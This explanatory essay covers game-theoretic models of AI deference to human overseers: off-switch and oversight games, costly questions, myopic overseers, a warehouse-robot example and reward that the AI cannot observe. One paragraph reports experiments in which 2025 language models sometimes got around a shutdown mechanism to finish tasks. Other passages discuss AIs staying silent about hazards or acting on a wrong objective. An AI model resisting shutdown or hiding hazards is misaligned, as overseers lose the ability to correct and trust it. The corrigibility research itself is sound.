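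Now suppose she can see the whole version number, so she can tell 1.0 from 1.1. Type B is worth −5 on 1.0 and +3 on 1.1. In the team optimum, she blocks on 1.0 and approves on 1.1 and 2.0, which is always correct for type B. For type A, her answer would be wrong on both older versions, because she would block a gain of 1 on 1.0 and approve a loss of 2 on 1.1. The AI therefore asks about type B and runs type A without asking. The average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, and the AI asks half as often as before.

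If the AI had kept asking every time, the better-informed overseer would still have raised the payoff to 7/6, which is half of the possible improvement. The other half required the AI to stop asking about type A.

Taking information away from the AI can also make it ask less. In another example, the AI can try to fix all the bugs in a program, at the risk of introducing new ones. The overseer knows whether she is a novice or an expert, and the AI can see how many bugs there are. All six combinations of skill level and bug count are equally likely.

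| | Few bugs | Some bugs | Many bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | +2 | +3 | +4 |
| Expert | −4 | −1 | +2 |

An AI that can tell all three levels apart acts without asking when there are many bugs, since fixing them helps either kind of programmer. It asks in the other two cases, and the overseer approves only if she is a novice. They get every case right, for an average payoff of 11/6. If the AI can no longer tell some bugs from many, it has to treat those two cases alike. Acting in both is better than asking in both, because asking would give up the +2 for an expert with many bugs to avoid a loss of 1 for an expert with some. The AI then asks only when there are few bugs, which is one-third of the time instead of two-thirds, and the average payoff falls to 5/3.

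In both examples, a pair of rules determines the set of states in which the action goes ahead. New information lets the team reach sets it couldn't reach before, and the team's optimal pair produces the best of these. That may require the AI to ask more or to ask less. The theorem about payoffs doesn't imply either, so a designer can't judge how well informed the overseer is by how often the AI asks.

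Garber and colleagues say they don't know how common such cases are in practice. Their examples prove that the simple picture can fail, but the researchers were free to choose payoffs that produce the failure.

### What a message can and cannot restore

If the AI's waiting crudely signals something to the overseer, an explicit message should help. Garber and colleagues add a round of cheap talk, in which each party sends one message from a fixed list before anyone acts. A longer list can never lower the best payoff the team can achieve, because the team can leave the extra messages unused.

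A simple rule for when the AI should defer works again if either party can communicate everything it observes. If the AI has a different message for each possible observation, it can report what it observes and then always defer. If the overseer has a different message for each of hers, she can report what she observes and the AI never needs to defer. In the File Deletion Game, the AI could say "legacy" or "modern" and leave the decision to her, or she could say "1.0" or "2.0" and leave it to the AI. Both arrangements earn 2, so either party can make the final decision once it knows what the other observed.

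A channel that is slightly too narrow can have the opposite effect on deference. In one example game, the overseer makes one of four equally likely observations. The AI sees X or Y with probability 1/4 each and Z with probability 1/2, independently of the overseer's observation.

| Overseer's observation | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +20 | −40 | −2 |
| 2 | −40 | +20 | −2 |
| 3 | −40 | −40 | +3 |
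| 4 | +40 | +40 | +20 |

With no useful messages, the AI does best by always asking, and the overseer approves only when she observes 4, for an average payoff of 7.5. With two messages, the AI can tell her whether it has seen X or Y, which is where her approval is most valuable. If it also asked about Z, it would have to reuse one of those messages, making that message less precise. It does better to act on Z without asking, for an average of 9.875. With a third message, it could report everything and go back to asking every time, for an average of 10.375.

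This example is adapted from one in Garber and colleagues' proof. Their version uses +2 instead of +3, which would let an AI with two messages do equally well by always asking. Changing the number to +3 breaks the tie, so the result they claim does hold. They also show that the same construction can make questions as rare as one likes, by making X and Y less likely and raising the stakes when they occur.

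Shortening the overseer's list of messages can also reduce deference. In another of their examples, she can send the AI one bit, which it uses to decide when her approval is worth asking for. Without that bit, the AI asks half as often and switches itself off whenever it doesn't ask. An AI that asks less may therefore be giving up actions it could have taken safely with her help, rather than acting on its own authority.

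### An overseer who learns nothing from being asked

In a team optimum, the overseer knows the AI's rule and can work out what a question implies. A real overseer may ignore that the AI chose to ask, and approve the action if its average payoff is positive given her own observation. Garber and colleagues call such an overseer "A-unaware", where A stands for the AI. The AI knows that she decides this way and chooses its best response.

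Garber and colleagues give three reasons for studying an overseer who draws no inference from the AI's behaviour. First, experiments they cite suggest that people who can't coordinate in advance often think only a step or two ahead about what others will do. Second, the team optimum can be hard to find, while this overseer's rule and the AI's best response to it are easy to calculate. They prove that deciding whether an off-switch game has a policy pair above a given payoff is NP-complete, by relating it to the problem of dividing a network into two parts with as many links between them as possible. Third, studying her helps check whether implicit communication causes the strange results about deference. It doesn't, because the overseer's rules in the three-version and bug-fixing examples are the same whether or not she draws any inference.

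But extra information is no longer guaranteed to help the team. Consider this game, again with equally likely cases:

| Overseer's situation | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

Suppose the overseer can tell only whether she is in situation 3. If she isn't, the average payoff is +0.25, so she approves. The AI asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and they earn 1/2. Now suppose she can tell all three situations apart. In situation 2 the average is −0.5, so she starts to block there, and they lose the +2 they had been getting when the AI saw A. The AI's best response is now to ask every time, and they earn only 1/3.

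She would have kept the 1/2 if she had realised that the AI asks only when it sees A. The team does worse because she has more detailed information but doesn't draw that conclusion. The AI would therefore have a reason to prefer an overseer who sees less, even though it shares her reward.

Better information for the AI still can't lower the shared payoff. The overseer's rule stays the same whatever the AI does, so the AI can treat her as part of its environment. The usual theorem for a single decision-maker then applies.

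### If the assumptions fail

The game assumes a single round, free questions, a common prior and an overseer who chooses rationally. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examined similar assumptions of a single round, a rational human and free feedback in the original off-switch game. CIRL is the original name for the assistance game, and "corrigibility" means an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down.

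An AI that shuts down can no longer observe, learn or act, as Freedman and Gleave point out, but a one-round game doesn't count this loss because the AI has nothing left to do. Suppose that switching the AI off in the File Deletion Game also ended work that would later be worth 6 to the overseer. Even crashing her computer, at −5, would then be better than shutdown, so the AI would have no reason to ask about either kind of code. A fully informed overseer would agree, since she counts the future work too. But this result depends on a refusal also shutting the AI down. If she could refuse the action and leave the AI running, the future work would continue either way, and the AI would have the same reason to ask as before.

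As in the original game, a large enough fee for asking outweighs the benefit. In the File Deletion Game, the AI stops asking about modern code once the fee is above 2.5. Full communication solves the information problem only if the fee is even lower. After the AI has told the overseer that the code is legacy, asking for her decision is worth 1.5 before the fee, while running the code is worth 1. Any fee above 0.5 therefore makes the AI run the code without permission, even if the report itself was free.

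Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon reach a related conclusion in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*. In their model, the human first tells the AI which option she prefers in each of several pairs, such as two risotto recipes. The AI uses these choices to estimate how much she values each option and how uncertain that estimate is. It then decides whether to carry out a new proposal, do nothing or defer to her. She chooses with some random error, which matters most when two options are close in value. If the difference between them is as large as the typical error, she picks the better one about 84 per cent of the time, and if it is twice as large, about 98 per cent.

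Their results depend on both the human's errors and the AI's uncertainty:

| | AI certain of her preferences | AI uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer never errs | Deferring is as good as anything else | Deferring is always optimal |
| Overseer sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of the errors and of the uncertainty |

An AI that is certain of its overseer's preferences has nothing to learn from her decision, so if she errs, she can only make things worse. If asking reduces the shared reward at all, such an AI acts without asking even a perfectly rational overseer, because it already knows her answer. An AI could therefore defer less as it learns her preferences. The three researchers conclude that people who want to keep the off switch should avoid penalising communication with the AI.

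They also ran 1,000 simulations in which the AI learned from 30 noisy choices. When the AI used only a single best estimate of the human's preferences, it never deferred. When it used any of three methods that tracked uncertainty, it sometimes deferred, and which method it used made little difference. This supports building uncertainty into such systems. But as in the original game, the human has all the private information, so the simulations don't test what happens when the AI knows something she doesn't.

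Some of the overseer's apparent errors may come from the way the AI asks. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that a person who has to choose between two options she can't compare may pick one today and the other tomorrow. This makes her look unreliable to the AI, which then has less reason to defer to her. Letting her answer that neither option is better would remove this false sign of unreliability.

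The common prior matters because the AI acts on its own probabilities. In the File Deletion Game, the AI expects to gain from running legacy code if it puts the chance of version 2.0 below 75 per cent. If it puts that chance at 80 per cent, it will expect a loss of 0.2 and switch itself off, although an overseer who considers the versions equally likely would have wanted it to go ahead. If its probabilities instead led it to overrate some other action, it could act when she would want it to ask. The game also has only one AI. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, examines whether deference carries over to settings with several.

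### Why one might want the AI to ask anyway

The team optimum maximises the overseer's expected reward by definition, but it can still be bad for her when it has the AI act alone. Garber and colleagues argue that the payoff in the model may not capture everything she cares about. It is the function that comes closest to describing what she acts to maximise, and many kinds of preference are hard to express in such a function.

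The reward lost through caution depends on the game and on what the overseer asks for. She might require the AI to consult her every time, or she might only forbid it to act without approval, which leaves it free to drop an action on its own.

| Game | Team optimum | AI never acts without approval | AI always asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| File Deletion Game | 1.75 | 1.25 | 1 |
| Three versions, overseer sees the full number | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
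| Bug fixing, AI sees all three levels | 1.83 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In the File Deletion Game, meeting the weaker requirement sacrifices noticeably less reward. The AI can ask about modern code and discard legacy code, so the overseer can always infer from a question that the code is modern.

Requiring approval may be worth even the larger of these losses if the AI could have the wrong objective. Suppose there is a small chance that it does. Acting alone, it would then produce a payoff of −100, but if it needed approval, the overseer would stop it, for a payoff of 0. In the File Deletion Game, requiring approval lowers the payoff by 0.5 when the AI has the right objective and raises it by 100 when it doesn't, so requiring approval is better if the chance of a wrong objective is above about one in 200. The overseer can't rely on the AI to make this calculation, because an AI with the wrong objective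 would use the wrong payoffs.

The AI also might not ask because it was built with errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that designers should expect errors in the first version of an advanced system and want it to accept correction anyway. An AI that defers because it is uncertain about the overseer's reward does so reliably only if its prior and its model of that reward are sound, and either might be wrong. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announcement of Carey's paper, gives an example of a weaker assumption, that one small, verified module works correctly. Freedman and Gleave call this dependence on a sound prior and model a real problem, though they add that any method can fail if people implement it wrongly. Their own objections are harder to dismiss this way, because a fee for asking changes what even a correctly built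 AI should do.

One proposal, from Benavoli and colleagues, gives deference a fixed priority over the task, so that it doesn't have to follow from the expected payoff. They use a lexical ranking, in which the AI first compares its options by whether they comply with a shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties. This prevents any task from outweighing compliance, which a sufficiently valuable task could do if compliance merely had a large weight.

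*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) applies a similar ranking to the partially observable game. It splits the AI's objective into five parts (deference, keeping the off switch available, truthfulness, limited side effects and the task) and weights them so that the task can't override the safety goals. The paper proves that an AI with this objective is corrigible in a single round, even when it has private information. For longer tasks, it proves a limit on the probability of a violation when the AI has learned each part with a small error. These guarantees apply only to an AI that has the ranked objective, and training would still have to produce one.

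There is some evidence that present methods don't reliably make models allow shutdown. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and others gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would lead to shutdown. Several leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around the shutdown mechanism to finish the work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the text that usually takes precedence over what a user types. As described, the experiment gave the models no private fact that would have justified carrying on, so it is poor evidence of the optimal behaviour in the File Deletion Game.

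Always asking loses the most reward when the AI can say little about what it knows. In the File Deletion Game, an AI that always asks and can't describe its code earns 1. If it also tells the overseer whether the code is legacy or modern, and she has time to answer, it earns 2, which is more than it could earn by acting alone on legacy code.

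## Why might the AI not raise a hazard that only it can see?

Asking the overseer is useful only if her answer depends on what the AI knows. If she would approve anything the AI asked about, a question takes up time and changes nothing. An AI that shares her reward then has a reason to keep quiet, even about an action it knows will harm her. Tong's theoretical preprint of July 2026 works out when this happens. It includes no experiments, so how far its results apply depends on how well its assumptions describe a real overseer.

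### Play or ask, trust or oversee

Tong takes the choices in his game from Overman and Bayati (2025). *The Oversight Game* starts with a trained AI that nobody will retrain and adds a simple layer of control. At each step the trained system proposes an action, and the AI either plays, which means going ahead, or asks. At the same time, the overseer chooses to trust or to oversee.

| | Overseer trusts | Overseer oversees |
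|---|---|---|
| AI plays | The action goes ahead | The action goes ahead |
| AI asks | The action goes ahead | She can allow it, replace it or stop it |

The overseer can't override an AI that chooses to play rather than ask. Overman and Bayati leave this power out to model settings where forcing an intervention would be too expensive or impossible and safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask. The AI and the overseer move simultaneously because people can't watch every decision as it happens, so in practice they decide beforehand how closely to watch.

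In the shared-reward version of their game, both parties lose a large amount for an unsafe action and a small amount for each question and each act of oversight. Both can see the state of the world. Tong keeps the four choices but gives each party private information. He also applies the oversight penalty only if the AI has asked, so an overseer who is ready to oversee but is never asked loses nothing by it.

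The overseer privately knows her reward type θ, which determines how much each outcome is worth to her. The AI privately knows ω (omega), the quality of the proposed action, which determines how likely each outcome is. The value of the action combines the two:

f(θ, ω) = the sum, over all outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given ω) × (value of the outcome given θ).

For instance, an action might lead to an on-time delivery nine times in ten, which is worth 500 to the overseer, and a late one once in ten, which is worth −200. The action's expected value is 0.9 × 500 − 0.1 × 200 = 430. If the overseer valued a late delivery at 0 instead, the same action would be worth 450. The AI knows the probabilities and the overseer knows the values, so neither can calculate the expected value alone.

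### The warehouse robot

In Tong's main example, a warehouse robot proposes a high-speed retrieval from a shelf. The robot has inspected the shelf and knows whether the retrieval is sound or hazardous. A hazardous retrieval topples the stack or drops the load 90 per cent of the time, and a sound one never does. The operator overseeing the robot knows how much a toppled stack matters to her but nothing about shelf mechanics.

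An operator is either strict or tolerant. For a strict operator, a sound retrieval is worth +430 and a hazardous retrieval is worth −840. A tolerant operator never loses by letting a retrieval go ahead, even if it is hazardous. Stopping a retrieval is worth 0 to either kind. Asking a question subtracts 100 from the reward, and overseeing subtracts nothing in this example. Both parties know that the chance of a hazard is 0.30, whichever kind the operator is.

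Suppose the operator is strict. If she goes by the 0.30, the retrieval is worth

0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = 301 − 252 = +49.

That is better than 0, so she trusts the robot. Suppose the robot finds that the retrieval is hazardous. It expects her to trust it whether or not it asks, so asking would lose 100 and the stack would still come down. The robot goes ahead without asking, and a strict operator loses 840 on average.

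Her decision depends on q, the chance of a hazard. The retrieval is worth 430(1 − q) − 840q to her, or 430 − 1270q, which is positive when q is below 430/1270, about 0.34. At q = 0.30, trusting is only just the better choice for her.

Whether the robot should ask about a hazard depends on b, the probability that the operator is strict. Suppose a strict operator would stop a hazardous retrieval when asked about it. Asking then avoids a loss of 840 with probability b but always loses 100, so it is worth asking when 840b is more than 100, or when b is above about 0.12. This can be true even when the operator probably wouldn't object.

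### The best pair of rules and the myopic one

Tong describes the team optimum for a single round as a choice of which kinds of action the AI asks about and which kinds of overseer oversee. The two sets have to fit each other, because what an overseer should do when asked depends on which actions lead to questions. Tong shows that the AI never needs to ask at random. The best achievable payoff is a convex function of the probabilities of asking, so it reaches its maximum at a point where each probability is 0 or 1.

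In the warehouse, this leaves four possible rules for when to ask. The last column gives the average change in the shared reward compared with never asking, assuming the operator is equally likely to be strict or tolerant.

| The robot asks | What a strict operator does when asked | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Never | – | 0 |
| Only about hazardous retrievals | Stops the retrieval | +96 |
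| Only about sound retrievals | Allows it | −70 |
| Always | Allows it | −100 |

The average gain of 96 comes entirely from hazardous retrievals. In 15 per cent of cases the retrieval is hazardous and the operator is strict, so asking saves 840 and loses 100, a net gain of 740. In another 15 per cent the retrieval is hazardous but she is tolerant, so asking loses 100 and saves nothing. The average is therefore 0.15 × 740 − 0.15 × 100 = 96. A robot that always asks does worse than one that never asks, because the operator learns nothing from its questions and goes on approving everything.

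Tong's second one-shot result describes an overseer he calls myopic. Like the "A-unaware" overseer in the off-switch examples, she infers nothing from being asked. She judges the action by the probability she started with. He suggests this could happen because nobody has told her what makes the AI ask, because she has no reason to believe the signal, or because the interface doesn't present the question as a warning.

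| | Chance of a hazard up to 0.34 | Chance of a hazard above 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a strict operator above 0.12 | The team optimum has the robot ask about hazards, but with a myopic operator it stays silent | The robot asks about hazards under both |
| Chance of a strict operator below 0.12 | The robot never asks under either | The robot never asks under either |

Tong calls the top left cell the region of avoidable harm. There, the robot knows the retrieval is hazardous, and asking would be worth the interruption if the operator took the question as a warning, but she won't. In the bottom row, the robot is right to stay silent, because asking isn't worth the interruption when so few operators would object.

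The team's decision about when to ask does not depend on the chance of a hazard. If the robot asks only about hazardous retrievals, a question makes the operator certain of the hazard, however unlikely she thought it before. The chance of a hazard affects only how often the rule is useful. But for a myopic operator, it determines whether she oversees the robot. If hazards occurred in 35 per cent of retrievals instead of 30, she would start to oversee and the failure would disappear. With equal chances of a strict and a tolerant operator, the average loss from silence is 320q, where q is the chance of a hazard. The loss climbs to about 108 as q approaches 0.34, then drops to zero because she starts to oversee. A moderately reliable robot can therefore be worse for her in this respect than an unreliable one, because she stops checking it on the basis of its record.

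If overseeing reduces the reward, the region grows in one direction and shrinks in the other. If examining a request reduced the reward by 40, the robot would ask only if b were above 100/800, or 0.125. But a myopic operator would keep trusting until q reached 470/1270, or 0.37.

The harm also depends on the robot being unable to drop an action on its own. The AI in the original off-switch game could do that, but here the robot can only play or ask. Suppose a hazardous retrieval is worth nothing to a tolerant operator. A robot that could drop it without asking would save 420 on average each time it found a hazard, compared with 320 from asking, and the operator would not need to understand anything. If a tolerant operator would instead gain 1,000 from the retrieval, perhaps because she needs the goods whatever the risk, dropping it would lose 80 on average, while asking would still gain 320.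 Asking is therefore most valuable when overseers disagree strongly about whether the risk is worth taking. The login case could easily be like this, since the executive might accept some failed logins for a faster service.

### Two equilibria of one game

Tong presents the myopic rule as a natural way for people to behave, not as an equilibrium. But with the warehouse numbers, silence and the team optimum are both equilibria of the same game.

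In the silent pattern, the robot always plays and the operator always trusts. If only the robot changed and asked about hazards, the operator would still trust it and they would lose 100. If only the operator changed and chose to oversee, nothing would change, because the robot never asks. Neither can gain by changing alone, so the pattern is an equilibrium. The team optimum is also an equilibrium, as it always is under a shared reward.

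The robot's silence is therefore a failure of coordination. The robot fully shares the operator's reward and would ask if it expected the answer to make a difference. An AI that maximised its ratings might also keep quiet about the hazard, so an observer couldn't tell from the silence which kind of AI it was. If the operator announced that she would stop any retrieval the robot asked about, a robot that shares her reward would begin to report hazards, but one that maximises its ratings would have no reason to.

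This trap can occur without private information. In one of Overman and Bayati's simulations, an agent crosses a grid where lava has appeared since its training, and both the agent and its overseer can see the lava. An unsafe step lowers their shared reward by 50, and asking and overseeing lower it by 0.1 each. If the agent acts without asking and the overseer trusts it, they lose 50 on an unsafe step. If only one of them changes, they lose 50.1, because a correction requires both asking and overseeing. If both change, they lose 0.2. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe pair of policies with the lowest possible oversight penalty exists, and that neither player can improve on it alone without giving up safety, but their theorem doesn't rule out the unsafe pair.

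The two learners in the simulation nevertheless found a good one. Unsafe steps fell from about 15 per cent to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, while the rates of asking and overseeing fell from about half of all steps to 28 per cent. The starting rates probably helped, because if each side intervenes at random half the time, asking and overseeing coincide in about a quarter of steps, and both learners can discover that the combination is rewarded. A robot whose operator has already settled on trusting it can't learn this, because its asking doesn't coincide with oversight.

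The overseer in that simulation was a program that learned alongside the agent. Overman and Bayati also ran 144 scenarios in which language models played both the overseer and an assistant using tools such as email and payment services. The two models learned to concentrate oversight on the risky steps. Overman and Bayati leave tests with human overseers to future work. The simulations show that two learners can find the useful convention when they can easily practise together, but an operator using an AI for real work may not provide thousands of rounds of practice.

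### What a costly question gives away

The myopic operator makes two mistakes. She chooses between trusting and overseeing as if her choice applied to every retrieval, but it affects only those the robot asks about, so she should consider what would be true if it had asked. When the robot does ask, she also ignores the fact that it was willing to give up some reward to do so.

At a hazard probability of 0.30, the operator is so close to the threshold that a question would make her stop the retrieval if it were just 1.2 times as likely in a hazardous retrieval as in a sound one. A strict operator who trusts the robot after a question must therefore believe that it asks almost as often when the retrieval is sound as when it is hazardous.

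In the silent equilibrium, that belief isn't strictly irrational. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on evidence, doesn't determine what to conclude from an event that had no chance of happening. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a game theory course at MIT, explains that the usual definition of equilibrium for signalling games leaves beliefs after an unexpected message open, which is why these games often have many equilibria. The receiver only has to act sensibly on some belief. If the operator thinks the robot asks only by accident, and that accidents are as common with sound retrievals as with hazardous ones, she should leave her estimate at 0.30 and carry on trusting.

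Economists have proposed tests to screen out equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. The best known is the intuitive criterion, which In-Koo Cho and David Kreps introduced in 1987. Under this test, a receiver who gets an unexpected message should rule out every kind of sender that could not gain from sending it, even if the receiver responded in the way that suited that sender best.

The silent equilibrium in the warehouse fails this test. If the retrieval is sound, the robot can't gain by asking, because at best the operator lets the retrieval go ahead, as it would have anyway, and asking lowers the reward by 100. If the retrieval is hazardous, asking could lead a strict operator to stop it, for an average gain of 320. Since only a hazard gives the robot a reason to ask, an operator who follows this reasoning concludes from a question that the retrieval is hazardous, and if she is strict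 she stops it. The robot expects this, so it asks when the retrieval is hazardous.

Wolitzky states the criterion for games in which only the sender has private information. It also applies here because the kind of operator is independent of the hazard and even a tolerant operator never gains from stopping a sound retrieval.

The argument depends on there being a penalty for asking. Without one, a robot with a sound retrieval would lose nothing by asking, so the operator couldn't rule that case out and silence would pass the test. This qualifies the earlier advice to avoid penalising communication. A high penalty stops the AI from asking when it should, but a question with no penalty may carry no information. Any penalty above zero is enough for the argument, so a small one is best. Tong suggests a related remedy, which is to limit the number of questions so that each one gives the overseer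 more information. A limit of five a week, for example, would do this without penalising any of them.

The argument also requires that the AI treat any loss from asking as its own. An AI that earned credit for looking careful would have a reason to ask about sound retrievals too, so its questions would not show that a retrieval was hazardous.

Wolitzky describes an objection to the intuitive criterion known as the Stiglitz critique. The criterion imagines the sender making a short speech about why its message should be believed, but if senders can make speeches, the model should include those speeches. In the warehouse, this suggests that if the robot can explain why it is asking, it should have a way to do so, so that the operator doesn't have to work out the explanation from game theory.

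A more recent model by Tommaso Denti (2021), which Wolitzky also covers, leads to the opposite conclusion about silence. The receiver must make some effort, possibly very little, to observe the message at all, and she won't make that effort for a message that never comes. Suppose the operator must spend a few seconds a day checking a queue of questions. If the robot never asks, she has no reason to check, and if she never checks, the robot has no reason to ask. Silence then persists, even though she would understand a question if she saw one. The remedy would be to make noticing effortless, for instance with an alarm she can't miss.

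### Would a person draw the inference?

Laboratory experiments partly support the myopic assumption and suggest when it will fail. *Cognitive Limitations* (Niederle and Vespa, 2023) reviews research on people who choose badly because they don't work out in which situations their choice matters.

One of their examples is close to the operator's problem. A jar contains seven red balls and three blue ones, and an experimenter draws one without showing it. A participant and two computers vote on its colour, and she wins a prize if the majority is right. One computer always votes red. The other is given the colour and votes for it. The participant knows the rule each computer follows but doesn't see their votes.

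She should vote blue, even though the ball is red 70 per cent of the time, because her vote makes a difference only if the computers disagree, and they disagree only when the ball is blue. Only about 15 per cent of participants voted blue.

When participants saw the computers' votes before casting their own, about three-quarters of those whose vote would be decisive chose correctly. This experience didn't help them much afterwards, as only 20 per cent chose correctly once they could no longer see the computers' votes. In another version, the instructions told participants that their vote would count only if the computers disagreed, and 54 per cent chose blue.

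In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction*, an early draft of the research, Esponda and Vespa (2012) tested the same people on votes they had seen and on votes they had to imagine. Of those who could draw the right conclusion in the first case, 79 per cent failed to do so in the second. Feedback after every round reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them. In the published version, *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory*, Esponda and Vespa (2014) reported that between 50 and 80 per cent of people chose badly, depending on the feedback.

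These results suggest that Tong's myopic operator is realistic if she must choose in advance between trusting and overseeing, for example by changing a setting at the start of a shift. She is then like a participant who must imagine the other votes. She is less realistic if she chooses after a question appears on her screen, because she can then reason from something that has happened. An interface that showed her the question first might prevent much of the harm, and a note that her decision applies only to retrievals the robot has flagged might also help.

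Participants in the experiments had an easier task than a real overseer in one respect: they knew exactly how the computers decided their votes, so they could have made the right inference. An operator seldom knows what makes her robot ask a question, and if it has asked many pointless ones, she may be right to discount the next. Even when they could see the other votes, about a quarter of participants chose wrongly.

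### Learning from what happens

The example so far has covered a single retrieval. If the same kind of retrieval comes up every day, a myopic operator can still learn from the results. She sees toppled stacks on her dashboard and concludes that high-speed retrievals are dangerous, without knowing why.

Tong assumes that the action keeps the same hidden quality from round to round, and measures her belief that it is hazardous in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. Each outcome raises or lowers the log-odds according to how much more likely it is under a hazardous action than under a sound one. If the action is hazardous, the average change, η (eta), is positive. L is the distance in log-odds from her starting belief to the threshold at which she begins to oversee, and M is the largest possible step towards it from one outcome. The expected number of rounds before she crosses the threshold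 is then between L/η and (L + M)/η. If the rounds went on indefinitely, she would become certain of the hazard.

Suppose a sound action damages the load 10 per cent of the time and a hazardous one 40 per cent, and the operator initially puts the probability of a hazard at 5 per cent. With the same threshold of 0.34, L is about 2.27, η about 0.31 and M about 1.39. She needs between 7 and 12 rounds on average to reach the threshold, and if she is strict she loses 840 in each round.

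The bounds apply only if every outcome that can follow a hazardous action can also follow a sound one. The warehouse example doesn't meet this condition because a sound retrieval never topples the stack, so she learns much faster. The first toppled stack or dropped load proves that the retrieval was hazardous, and this happens after 1/0.9, or about 1.1, rounds on average.

Learning from outcomes can't prevent the first accident, and it helps later only if the same hazard comes back. The race condition in the login module might appear in only one rewrite. The executive would learn something about rewrites in general from a morning of failed logins, but she wouldn't get another chance to reject that one.

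### Asking now to be believed later

The robot can speed this up by asking about a hazardous retrieval even though it expects the operator to trust it this time. Tong assumes that the operator knows the robot asks only about hazards, but that she must choose between trusting and overseeing before she sees whether it has asked. The first question therefore comes too late to stop the retrieval. But it makes her certain of the hazard, and if she is strict, she stops the retrieval in every later round.

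The robot pays 100 in each round, and the benefit begins one round late. If γ (gamma) is the weight of a reward one round from now relative to a reward today, this policy gives a higher expected reward than never asking when

b > 100/(840γ).

With γ at 0.9, the policy raises the expected total only if the chance of a strict operator is above 0.13, compared with 0.12 when a question takes effect at once. If she is equally likely to be strict or tolerant, the expected gain is 2,780 over an unlimited number of rounds. The total rises by 6,560 with a strict operator but falls by 1,000 with a tolerant one, because the robot keeps asking her about a hazard she doesn't mind. Tong points out that these repeated questions are wasteful and doesn't claim that the policy is the best available.

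The delay in this result is a little odd, because the operator knows that the robot asks only about hazards, and in Tong's game she loses nothing by overseeing unless it asks. A strict operator could oversee from the beginning, and the robot's first question would then prevent the first accident. She doesn't because Tong assumes that she considers only her current estimate of the hazard. The result therefore describes someone who can learn from a question after seeing it but doesn't prepare for one, which is fairly close to what the voting experiments found.

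The model also assumes that the operator already knows what a question from the robot means. If she doesn't know that the robot asks only about hazards, a question won't make her certain of anything, and she has to learn what questions mean as well as what retrievals do. The model shows how a convention that both sides understand can overcome a delay, but not how they would come to share that convention.

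Tong doesn't find the best policy over many rounds, which would combine learning from outcomes with asking. He derives the thresholds by assuming that the overseer's type and the action's quality are independent, and he doesn't work out what happens if they are related, as they would be if strict operators tended to run the warehouses with the worst shelves. He also doesn't cover tasks where one action changes the situation for the next.

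The warehouse numbers allow a rough comparison of the two ways of learning, which he doesn't make. Suppose the operator is strict, later rounds count as much as the first, and a retrieval that goes well leaves her trusting. Suppose also that once she knows about the hazard, the robot asks each time and she stops the retrieval. A question in the first round is then useful only if that retrieval would have gone well, since she would have learned just as much from a toppled stack. In the 10 per cent of cases where it would have gone well, the question prevents about 1.1 further rounds of harm at 740 each. The average benefit is about 82, which is less than the 100 lost by asking, so the robot would do slightly better to wait for the first accident. If a hazardous action instead damaged 40 per cent of loads and a sound one 10 per cent, the same question would spare a strict operator at least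 six further harmful rounds on average, a benefit of over 4,600.

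## What does the AI learn from an outcome if it cannot see the reward?

The warehouse operator can learn about the hazard from a toppled stack, but the robot can't learn from it whether she is strict or tolerant. The same stacks topple for both kinds of operator, who differ only in how bad they consider the result, and the robot in Tong's game never sees the reward value.

In most reinforcement learning, the learner sees the reward it receives, because the reward arrives as a number after it acts. In an assistance game, the AI may never see the reward, just as a trustee can manage money for a child's benefit for years without finding out how much good it did.

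A reward signal is a number or rating that the AI can see, such as a star rating in an app. A person or device produces the signal from its own observations, so it may equal the reward value, follow it loosely or be unrelated to it.

### A flight with two stops

An assistant books a cheap flight with two stops for a traveller, who is the overseer here. She is equally likely to mind stops or not mind them. Compared with not booking it, the flight is worth −40 to her if she minds and +60 if she doesn't. She knows whether she minds, but the assistant doesn't.

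Bayes' rule shows how much the assistant should learn from anything it observes afterwards:

new odds that she minds = old odds × (probability of the observation if she minds) / (probability if she doesn't).

Suppose the flight arrives on time 90 per cent of the time, whoever is on board. The fraction is then 1, so the odds stay at 50:50 no matter how many flights arrive on time. If the assistant could see a reward of −40, it would know at once that she minds.

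The assistant can also watch what she does. Suppose 80 per cent of travellers who mind stops would switch to a direct flight, and 10 per cent of the others would switch for another reason. If she rebooks, the odds that she minds stops become 8 to 1, a probability of 0.89. If she keeps the booking, the probability falls to 0.18, so the assistant also learns something when she does nothing.

Finally, an accounts clerk sees the invoice and gives the booking five stars because the fare was low. The clerk would have given the same rating for either type of traveller.

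| The assistant observes | Probability if she minds stops | Probability if she doesn't | New probability that she minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flight arrives on time | 90% | 90% | 0.50 |
| A reward value of −40 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| She rebooks | 80% | 10% | 0.89 |
| She keeps the booking | 20% | 90% | 0.18 |
| Five stars from the clerk | 95% | 95% | 0.50 |

The clerk's rating is honest and gives information about the fare. But an assistant that mistook the rating for the reward value would conclude that the traveller doesn't mind stops, and would be wrong half the time.

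The assistant can learn from the rebooking only because it has a theory of how travellers behave, here the figures 80 and 10. With the wrong figures, it would draw the wrong conclusion from the same event. It would not need such a theory if it saw the correct reward value, which raises the question of why anyone would design a model in which the AI cannot see the reward.

### Why assistance games hide the reward value

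The AI cannot see the reward mainly because nobody can calculate it. A device that calculated the correct reward after every outcome would have to contain the reward function that the designers were unable to write down. The traveller could report how satisfied she was, but that report would be an action, and in the model her actions already count as evidence about θ.

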